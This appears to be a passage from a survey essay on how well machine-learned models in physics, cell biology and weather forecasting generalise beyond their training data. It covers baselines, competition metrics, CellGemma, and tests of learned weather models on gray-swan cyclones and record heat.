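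Familiar physics can also lead models to wrong answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a world with altered rules and asking how much various quantities would change. The models never got the direction of a change wrong, but 23 of their 60 numerical answers followed from ordinary physics instead of the altered rules.

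In the hardest of these tests, researchers do not tell the model that there is anything to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where one law differed from ordinary physics. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law completely and support it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but its reports always contained claims that its experiments did not support. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was noticing that something needed explaining.

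In one successful run, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Two laws fitted both collisions. The balls might swap colours, or each might flip to the other colour. More collisions between red and blue balls could not have shown which law was right. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should both stay red if balls swap colours and both turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

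## Models that predict how cells respond to gene changes

Several groups have trained large neural networks to predict how a cell responds when one of its genes is turned up or down. Biologists have no law of the cell to check these models against, as Newton's law can be used to check a network trained on planetary orbits, so they have to judge the models by how well they predict new experiments. In 2025 two studies found that very simple rules did about as well or better. By December 2026 one large model, Google DeepMind's CellGemma, had clearly beaten one of those rules. The winners of an international competition a few weeks earlier had relied heavily on experiments already done in other kinds of cell.

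### Turning genes up and down

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA. Sequencing machines can count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in a single cell, which gives a list of numbers called an expression profile. Experimenters can then use CRISPR, a molecular tool that targets a chosen gene, to turn that gene's activity up or down, and measure the profile again. The models in this section have to predict the second profile.

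Changing a gene with CRISPR is an intervention. In untouched cells, the activity of two genes may rise and fall together because one affects the other, or only because a third gene controls both. CRISPR experiments can tell these cases apart, but they can't cover every combination of genes and cell types. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs, and the same change can have different effects in different kinds of cell.

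Researchers hoped that a foundation model trained on profiles of millions of cells, most of them undisturbed, would learn how genes relate to one another. A few experiments would then be enough to adapt it to predict the effects of gene changes.

### The additive baseline

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their first data set came from earlier experiments on K562, a human leukaemia cell line, in which researchers had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single activations and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random divisions of the pairs.

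They compared the models with two baselines. "No change" predicts that the cell will look like an untreated one. The additive baseline adds up the effects of the two single activations:

predicted profile = profile with A activated + profile with B activated − untreated profile

The profiles are on a logarithmic scale, so adding effects corresponds to multiplying changes in activity. If activating A doubles a gene's activity and activating B triples it, the additive baseline predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. Neither baseline uses any data on pairs.

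Here is the calculation for three genes, with invented numbers:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| A activated | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| B activated | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Additive prediction for both | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Measured with both activated | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The study defines error as the distance between the predicted and measured profiles, which is the square root of the sum of the squared misses. The additive prediction misses by 0.6, 0 and 0.8, so its error is 1.0. The "no change" prediction misses by 1.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so its error is 1.9. The real test used the 1,000 most active genes.

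All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same with other measures of error and other selections of genes. Mistakes in running the models are unlikely to explain it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review the code, and the developers of one model sent a correction that made that model's results worse. For two of the models, the researchers also filled in the true activity of the activated genes, which could only have helped.

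The additive baseline does not model how genes affect one another, but it starts from good data, the measured effects of changing each of the two genes. Its predictions would be exactly right if the genes acted independently.

### Interactions between genes

Biologists are most interested in the pairs for which the additive baseline is wrong, because the error suggests that the two genes affect the same process. In the table, Gene 1 rises by less than the sum of the two effects, which geneticists call buffering. Gene 3 rises by more than the sum, which they call synergy. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested 124 pairs against 1,000 genes and found interactions in 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations, or about 4%. Buffering was roughly four times as common as synergy.

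They then checked whether the models could find these interactions. They counted a model as predicting an interaction if its prediction differed from the additive prediction by more than a threshold, and they tried every threshold. The test doesn't work for the additive baseline, which never differs from itself, but it does work for "no change". In the table, "no change" differs from the additive prediction by 1.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so a threshold of 1 picks out Gene 1, which is a real interaction. "No change" has some success because it differs most from the additive prediction where the expected effect is large, and large effects often fall short of the sum, but it can never find synergy.

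None of the deep-learning models did better than "no change". They mostly predicted buffering too, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom correct. The reason seems to be that their predictions varied too little. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters activated. Most of the models predicted almost no change in two haemoglobin genes, even when the single activations had strong effects, so these two genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions.

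### Genes nobody has perturbed

A harder task is to predict the effect of changing a gene that appears in none of the training experiments. The additive baseline is no use here, because it needs the single effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two others. One predicts the average profile over all the training perturbations, whatever the new gene is. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

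Y is the table of measured profiles, with a row for each gene and a column for each perturbation. G has ten numbers describing each measured gene, P has ten describing each perturbation, W is a ten-by-ten table of fitted weights, and b is the average profile. The tests used experiments that reduced the activity of genes in K562 cells and in RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline.

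The linear model can take its gene descriptions (G) and perturbation descriptions (P) from other sources, which made it possible to test which kind of pretraining helps. With G from two foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, the linear model beat the average-profile baseline but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training experiments. With P from experiments in the other cell line, it consistently beat every other model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues concluded that pretraining on perturbation data improved the predictions, while pretraining on large collections of cells gave only a small benefit.

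The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation models. To describe the knockdown of a gene in RPE1 cells, the best linear model used the effects of turning down the same gene in K562 cells. Its input was therefore close to the answer, and its predictions were better for genes that behave similarly in the two lines. The benchmark is also narrow, with four data sets from two kinds of cell.

### What the scores measure

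The average profile is surprisingly hard to beat, given that it is the same prediction whichever gene is perturbed. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) traced this partly to how researchers score the models. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes relative to untreated cells. Suppose that perturbations change four genes by −2, −1, +2 and +1 on average, and that turning down gene X changes them by −2, −1, +2 and +2. Predicting the average gives a correlation of 0.97, although the prediction contains no information about X.

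On this score, the average response beat all three models tested, on all ten data sets, at predicting the effects of single perturbations that were not in the models' training data. The perturbed cells in these data sets have a lot in common. In two widely used sets, the experimenters had chosen genes with related functions. In RPE1 cells, many different perturbations damage the chromosomes, and the cells respond by no longer dividing. As a result, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells.

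Viñas Torné and colleagues therefore proposed scoring models only on the effects that distinguish one perturbation from another. In the example, subtracting the average leaves 0, 0, 0 and +1 for gene X, and the average-response baseline predicts zero for all four. Under this scoring, predicting unseen perturbations was substantially harder than it appears from the usual scores, though some models partly recovered the effects of groups of genes that work together.

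The same observation can be used to defend the deep-learning models. If a prediction that contains no information scores high, a model's failure to beat it may be due to a flaw in the metric. Saram Consulting's survey of the field, *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), reports a rebuttal along these lines, that the benchmarks' metrics are miscalibrated. One way to check a metric is to repeat an experiment and use the first result to predict the second. If that prediction barely scores higher than the average response, the metric can't separate good models from uninformative ones. The objection has some force against comparisons with the average response, but less against comparisons with the additive baseline, which makes a different prediction for every pair and won on several metrics.

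A larger comparison found that the ranking does depend on the metric. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, ran 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 metrics. When they correlated predicted and measured gene activity, the correlation was above 0.95 for most data sets, because most genes hardly change. By this measure, weak perturbations looked easiest to predict, since the cells still resemble untreated ones. When they scored the changes instead, strong perturbations looked easiest. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes change, both for new single perturbations and for new combinations.

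No method consistently generalized to unseen cell types under any of the metrics, and accuracy fell as the new cells became less like those in the training data. Li and colleagues also found that the foundation models' predictions became more alike after fine-tuning. The longer they trained scGPT, the closer its predictions came to the average.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up an annual competition to measure progress. In the first one, entrants had to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when an experimenter turns down a single gene. Of the 300 genes used, 150 were for training, 50 for a public leaderboard and 100 for the final test, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*, written by one of the entrants. The held-out test therefore consisted of interventions on genes absent from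 the training set, in the same type of cell.

More than 300 teams made final submissions to the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines on all the metrics. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". They gave their network some of the statistics those baselines use, including how often each gene had changed in the training experiments.

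One of the competition's three metrics was the average error for each gene, and almost every model did worse on it than the baseline. Another checked whether the predicted effect of a perturbation was closer to its own true effect than to those of other perturbations. Entrants noticed that they could raise this score by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose that turning down X raises two genes by 1 each, turning down Y raises them by 0.2 and 0.1, and a cautious model predicts 0.3 each for X. The prediction's errors add up to 1.4 when compared with X's true effect and 0.3 when compared with Y's, so it looks like a prediction for Y. Multiplying the prediction by ten changes these totals to 4 and 5.7, so it now counts as correct. But the average error has risen from 0.7 to 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change at all. Teams could do this freely because the rules did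 not penalize an average error worse than the baseline's.

Chu, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, describes entrants who raised their scores by submitting untreated cells as raw counts and perturbed cells as logarithms, which made almost every gene appear to change. A place on the leaderboard was therefore weak evidence that a model had learned any biology. Arc responded by adding a prize for the best average rank over seven metrics, and it widened the scoring again the following year.

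### New cell lines in 2026

For the second competition, Arc supplied no training set. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants received a list of genes to turn down and profiles of unperturbed cells from six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. Arc made the change because many of the cells that matter in medicine are difficult or impossible to experiment on, so biologists need to transfer results to them from the cells they can use.

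| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cells | One line of embryonic stem cells | Three unfamiliar lines |
| Perturbation data from the test cells | 150 knockdowns | None |
| Perturbation data from other cells | Allowed | Allowed |
| Metrics in the main ranking | Three | Six |
| Winner | BioMap Research | Illumina |

The sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced its win on 19 November. The most detailed account of the results is a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). According to its headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina scored 0.440. FlowState, a two-person team, came second with 0.335, and the next five teams scored within 0.02 of FlowState.

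The cells were new to the entrants, but of the 300 knockdowns in the final test, 277 already appeared in public data on K562 cells and 298 in data on two other lines. The top five teams all started from a knockdown's effects in other cells and adjusted them to suit the unperturbed state of the new cells. Illumina drew on its own CRISPR experiments in more than 200 cell lines and used methods from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies, to decide how much weight to give each one. FlowState, a two-person team with no laboratory or pretrained network, cleaned and combined 222 public data sets from 128 studies. The third-placed team, from the company Xaira Therapeutics, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with measured knockdowns and then corrected the result statistically.

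This is the same lesson that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues drew from their linear model, but on a much larger scale. It is still unclear how much the winners added to the experimental data they borrowed. DeepTech gives no score for the natural baseline, which would copy the response to the same knockdown from another cell line. However, David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said at the award event that current models do not yet add much information to a direct measurement in another line. Illumina's lead may therefore come as much from its data as from its model.

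Arc's own analysis found that, for a given knockdown, the ten best models on the leaderboard predicted responses that were too alike in different cell lines. The predicted responses had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with a measured similarity of 0.55. Some of that gap may come from noise, which makes two measured responses look less alike than they are, but the models had plainly learned more about what cells share than about how they differ. They also predicted too many effects. A typical knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes in the experiments on the leaderboard lines, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. The entries did noticeably worse on one of the three final lines, from a brain tumour, in which the typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two.

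### CellGemma

CellGemma, which Google DeepMind released on 1 December 2026, is a language model that reads and writes genes as well as words. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it on 564 million cell profiles, then fine-tuned it on experiments with 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and immune signals as well as gene changes (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). They had it predict only how each response differs from the average one, so that training can't succeed by reproducing the average.

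Wang and colleagues tested it in 32 settings, each of which held back something different, such as a drug, a gene or a cell line. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so even an ideal model would fall short of a correlation of 1. Scores are therefore shares of what was achievable. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, against 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covered a similar range. It beat the average response in all 32 settings. Some of the correlations behind these figures are:

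| What was new in the test | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| A drug | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| A cell line, with known drugs | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| A gene, in K562 cells | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| A gene, in RPE1 cells | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| A gene, in the 2025 challenge data | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| A pair of genes, each perturbed alone before | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A pair of genes, neither perturbed before | 0.55 | 0.49 |

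The drug rows come from a collection called Tahoe-100M. Over the 14 drug settings, CellGemma's correlations average 0.41, compared with 0.23 for the baseline. Over the eight settings with gene changes, they average 0.50, compared with 0.41. These gains are real progress, because this kind of correlation favours the average response, but they are smaller for gene changes than for drugs. The comparison also leaves out the additive baseline, which is harder to beat when both genes in a pair have been perturbed alone, so these results do not overturn the 2025 finding about pairs of genes.

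Wang and colleagues also used the model to choose new experiments. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack cells that carry a particular marker. They work well against some blood cancers but less well against solid tumours, partly because many tumour cells carry too little of the marker. The team wanted to raise the amount of one such marker, GPNMB, on thyroid cancer cells. They ran more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to look for changes that would do this (Ortiz, 2026, *New Google open model speeds cancer research*).

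Colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania then tested some of the candidates in the laboratory. None of the perturbations they tested had been in CellGemma's training or evaluation data. Some compounds increased GPNMB on the surface of the cancer cells and helped CAR T cells kill them. The effect varied between the three cell lines, with almost no added benefit in TPC-1, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *CellGemma* (2026).

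These are novel predictions about interventions, so they are among the harder tests a model can pass. How strongly these results support CellGemma depends on how often compounds that a chemist picked without the model would have worked as well. A compound that is absent from the training data can also closely resemble one that is in it.

### Mechanism and the example of p53

Some developers have claimed that their models do more than predict. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of the foundation model Geneformer as writing that it "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics". Geneformer was one of the models that performed worse than the additive baseline.

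CellGemma's results are better, but a model could achieve them without representing how genes control one another. It could learn which perturbations tend to have similar effects and which cells tend to respond alike, then combine the two. This would be a predictive fit, though one based on interventions, and would be useful for choosing experiments. Finding a compound that raises GPNMB is even a case of manipulation and control, which Woodward treats as the mark of an explanatory relationship. But the model's ranking of compounds does not show how the compound acts, so it gives researchers little help in working out why the compound did almost nothing in TPC-1. The base-pairing rule of the double helix, by contrast, shows which piece of DNA a new primer will copy and why a mismatched one fails.

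The RPE1 and K562 cells show what a mechanism would add. RPE1 cells stop dividing when their chromosomes are damaged because they have a working copy of p53, a gene that halts division in damaged cells. K562 cells lack one. A biologist who knows this can see that p53 is missing from unperturbed K562 cells and predict that they will mostly keep dividing after the same damage. Copying the response from RPE1 cells would give the wrong answer, and averaging over many cell lines would give an answer that is wrong for both.

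A model that had learned the mechanism should also predict what happens when researchers alter that mechanism. Researchers could test this by having the model predict the effect of a knockdown that damages chromosomes in RPE1 cells, first alone and then with p53 also turned down. In the second prediction, the halt in cell division should largely disappear. The additive baseline would fail this test because it would add the effects of losing p53 to those of a halt that no longer happens.

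## Learned weather models on storms outside their training data

Forecasting centres have run models based on the physical equations of the atmosphere since the 1950s. In the last few years, neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken these models on routine forecasts. At least one such network also responds realistically to disturbances unlike anything in its training data. But when researchers retrained a network without any examples of strong tropical cyclones, it could not forecast them. Newer networks predict record heat and the tracks of cyclones better than the leading physics-based ensemble does, although the strongest storms were not withheld from their training data.

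### Two kinds of forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box to calculate how fast each quantity is changing. It uses these rates to update the values to a few seconds or minutes later, then recalculates the rates and repeats. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers estimate their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. They tune some of the numbers in these formulas to observations, so a physics-based model contains predictive fits as well as laws.

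A learned weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs the state 6 to 24 hours later, with no equations of atmospheric physics built in. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based model. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, with each output becoming the next input. It still finishes at least 10,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

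*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On ordinary scores for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperatures over land better than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind better than HRES.

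Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Its main score measures how far the forecast probabilities are from what happened, so lower is better. For forecasts three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a score 25% lower than ECMWF's. A simple statistical correction, fitted to past forecasts at each location, lowered ECMWF's score by 14%, but WeatherNext 2's score was still about 13% lower than the corrected one.

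### Training without strong storms

Learned weather models are mostly tested on familiar weather. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested one on storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers simulated gray swans by removing the strongest storms from the training data.

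The model was FourCastNet, and the data were ERA5 snapshots from 1979 to 2015. A tropical cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Sun and colleagues took 988 hectopascals (hPa) as roughly the threshold for Category 3 and 970 hPa for Category 5, the strongest. (Storms look weaker in ERA5 than they really were.) They trained five networks from different random starting points on each of five data sets, 25 networks in all:

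| Training set | What was missing | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of snapshots, none with a strong storm | About the same |
| No strong storms | Every snapshot with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Barely below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Snapshots with such storms there | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
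| None in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with such storms there | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The test used all 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, every network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The networks trained without strong storms could forecast a weak storm strengthening for about a day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa. When they started from a storm already stronger than this, they forecast weakening. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, all their forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hPa, while almost all the forecasts from the full and random networks fell below 970 hPa. The random set was as small as the set without strong storms, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

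The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones, so ordinary scores did not show that these networks underestimated the intensity of strong cyclones. A forecaster who had checked only those scores would have warned of a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

### Learning from another ocean

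Networks whose training data lacked strong storms from just one ocean did much better on that ocean's storms than networks trained on no strong storms at all. The western Pacific supplied about 51% of the cyclones missing from the "no strong storms" set. Yet for 3 of the 13 test storms in that ocean, networks trained without its strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data. These networks had evidently learned something about strong cyclones that did not depend on where the cyclones formed, even though the inputs reveal the location.

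Training on intense storms outside the tropics did not enable the networks to forecast strong tropical cyclones. The "no strong storms" set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The two kinds of storm also differ in how wind relates to pressure. In Woodward's terms, what the networks had learned was invariant under a change of ocean but not under a large change in storm strength.

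A law of motion applies at any strength. Away from the surface, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × slope = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of constant pressure rises away from the centre. At 20 degrees latitude and 100 km from the centre, a wind of 40 metres per second needs a slope of 1.8 metres per kilometre. Twice the wind needs 6.9. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the second figure without having seen such a storm.

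Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on the full data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong storms, so a network could forecast Category 5 storms fairly well while violating one of the main laws that govern them. The missing balance therefore cannot explain why only the second group failed. Sun and colleagues attribute that failure to the missing examples, and they doubt that imposing the balance would be enough to fix it.

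In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data altered so that rain from similar storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

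This shows that distant storms affect the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data falsely showed even the wettest air producing only 30 mm of rain. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, is a cleaner test, but it would have required retraining GraphCast from scratch at great expense.

### Disturbances unlike the training data

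An earlier set of experiments had given a more hopeful picture. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed Pangu-Weather in four ways for which theory and observation already supply the answer. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would have changed this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

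next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average]

Here N is the network. With no disturbance, the right-hand side equals the average, so any departure from the average must come from the disturbance. The training had not forced effects to spread at a realistic speed, and Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once.

In one test of a learned weather model, researchers lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the North Pacific without adding any wind to match. After an hour, the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise. After six hours, it blew nearly along the contours, as expected from the Earth's rotation. On the equator, where the rotation does not deflect the wind, the wind turned more slowly.

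The other tests also went well. Steady heating in the tropics produced the expected chain of waves, and a dip in the Pacific jet stream grew into realistic storms. In the Atlantic, areas of low pressure grew into hurricanes only if their initial pressure was more than about 5 hPa below that of their surroundings. Removing all the water vapour from the air made even a strong low die away.

The dry hurricane result is the least convincing of these, because a network that had learned only that hurricanes occur in moist air would produce it too. The turning wind is harder to explain as a learned association, because outside the tropics the wind is almost never as far out of balance with the pressure as it was at the start of that test. However, Hakim and Masanam judged the responses mostly by eye and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model.

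The Pangu-Weather results do not conflict with the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet failed on cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Pangu-Weather was tested on arrangements of air unlike those in its training data, but that data did include strong hurricanes.

Researchers have since used models to create storms that nobody has observed. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for and found small changes to the starting conditions that would turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022 westward into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm was more than 20 hPa deeper than Sandy. No real storm exists to check it against, and a search like this can also find errors in the model that happen to produce the desired track.

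### Small errors that grow too slowly

Tiny errors in a forecast's starting conditions should grow very quickly around thunderstorms, then spread to larger scales until even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in the learned model Pangu-Weather. If errors really grew that slowly, better measurements could extend the range of forecasts without limit.

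In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned or partly learned models with starting errors a thousandth of their usual size. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly in some models, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result depended on the type of processor used. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of errors.

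The slow growth of small errors in learned models makes little difference to today's forecasts, because the butterfly effect takes over only when starting errors are about a tenth of their present size. The slow growth may even help. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of those motions without simulating them, so it avoids the errors they would add to the forecast. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time, small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

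The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to build up. A simpler system, with 8 slow variables that stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones, helps to separate the two causes. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept the slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so the missing fast variables matter whatever the number of steps. Networks given all the variables at the shortest step reproduced the rapid error growth. But as with the orbit networks, the more physical model gave worse forecasts, which for the slow variables were about seven times worse than those from the coarsest data.

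But a learned model can depart from the usual physics without being wrong. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) present evidence that different learned models represent the atmosphere in similar ways. They suggest that the models may be solving physical equations different from those conventional models use.

### Record heat and strong cyclones

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on records, meaning values beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month. Counting each grid point and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES beat all the learned models on these records at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped.

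Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair, because training had pushed those models to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that whenever a physics-based run forecasts a day 10 degrees hotter than usual, the day turns out 10 degrees hotter half the time and 6 degrees hotter the other half. A network that minimises its squared error will forecast 8 degrees, for an average squared error of 4, compared with 8 for the run. But if the record is 9 degrees above usual, the network will never forecast a record. On the days that break it, the network's forecast will be 2 degrees too low and the run's will be correct.

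This could account for much of the apparent ceiling, but probably not for everything that Zhang and colleagues found. They also compared how well GraphCast and HRES identified record days when the warning threshold could be raised or lowered. In the example, the network would do as well as the run if any forecast above 7 degrees counted as a warning. In the actual comparison, HRES still did better than GraphCast. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two recent studies in which learned models carried more information about extremes after their forecasts were recalibrated.

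The newer ensembles avoid the problem because they forecast a range of outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records. The comparison covers only one year, and its result depends on which data define a record. Against ERA5, the learned models' advantage was inconsistent. They did better again against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but still missed about half the station records entirely.

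Learned models therefore no longer do much worse than physics-based models at forecasting record heat, but they may still be unable to extrapolate. Both studies define records locally, and a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. A network could therefore forecast many of these records by translocation, as GraphCast apparently did in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can extrapolate.

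The results for cyclones are similar. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but underestimated the strongest winds. Google DeepMind has since corrected much of this error in a specialised version also trained on a database of observed cyclones. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, this version predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, and its track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. The underestimate therefore came partly from the training data. But these models had strong storms in their training data, so the results do not show how well they would forecast such storms without having trained on any.

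### Equations with learned parts

Some models combine the two approaches. NeuralGCM, from Google, solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and other processes that conventional models parameterise. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) describes the network as learning the difference between what the equations produce and what ERA5 shows. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) surveys later hybrids, including a version of the German ICON model with cloud formulas found by searching through data. Together with the older models, they form a range:

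| Model | Large-scale air motion | Clouds and other small-scale processes |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | Equations | Formulas with some tuned numbers |
| ICON with learned formulas | Equations | Some formulas found from data |
| NeuralGCM | Equations | Neural network |
| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | Neural network | The same neural network |

Even the last row depends on physics, because ERA5 and the starting conditions for most forecasts come partly from a physics-based model.

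A warmer climate tests whether a model's fitted parts still work. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used data from 1959 to 1968 to prepare Aurora, a purely learned model, and then tested it on later years, up to 2022. Its temperature errors were larger when temperatures were further from those of that first decade. Continually updating the model with recent results kept its accuracy steadier. Observing systems also changed over those years, so warming may not be the only cause of the errors.

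Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, gave NeuralGCM a harder test by warming the whole sea surface by up to 4°C. The sea surface in most places rarely varies by more than 2°C from year to year. They compared 36-year runs with seven physics-based climate models:

| Change per degree of sea warming | Physics-based models, +4°C | NeuralGCM, +2°C | NeuralGCM, +4°C |
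|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05°C | 0.97°C | 0.75°C |
| Rain and snow | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

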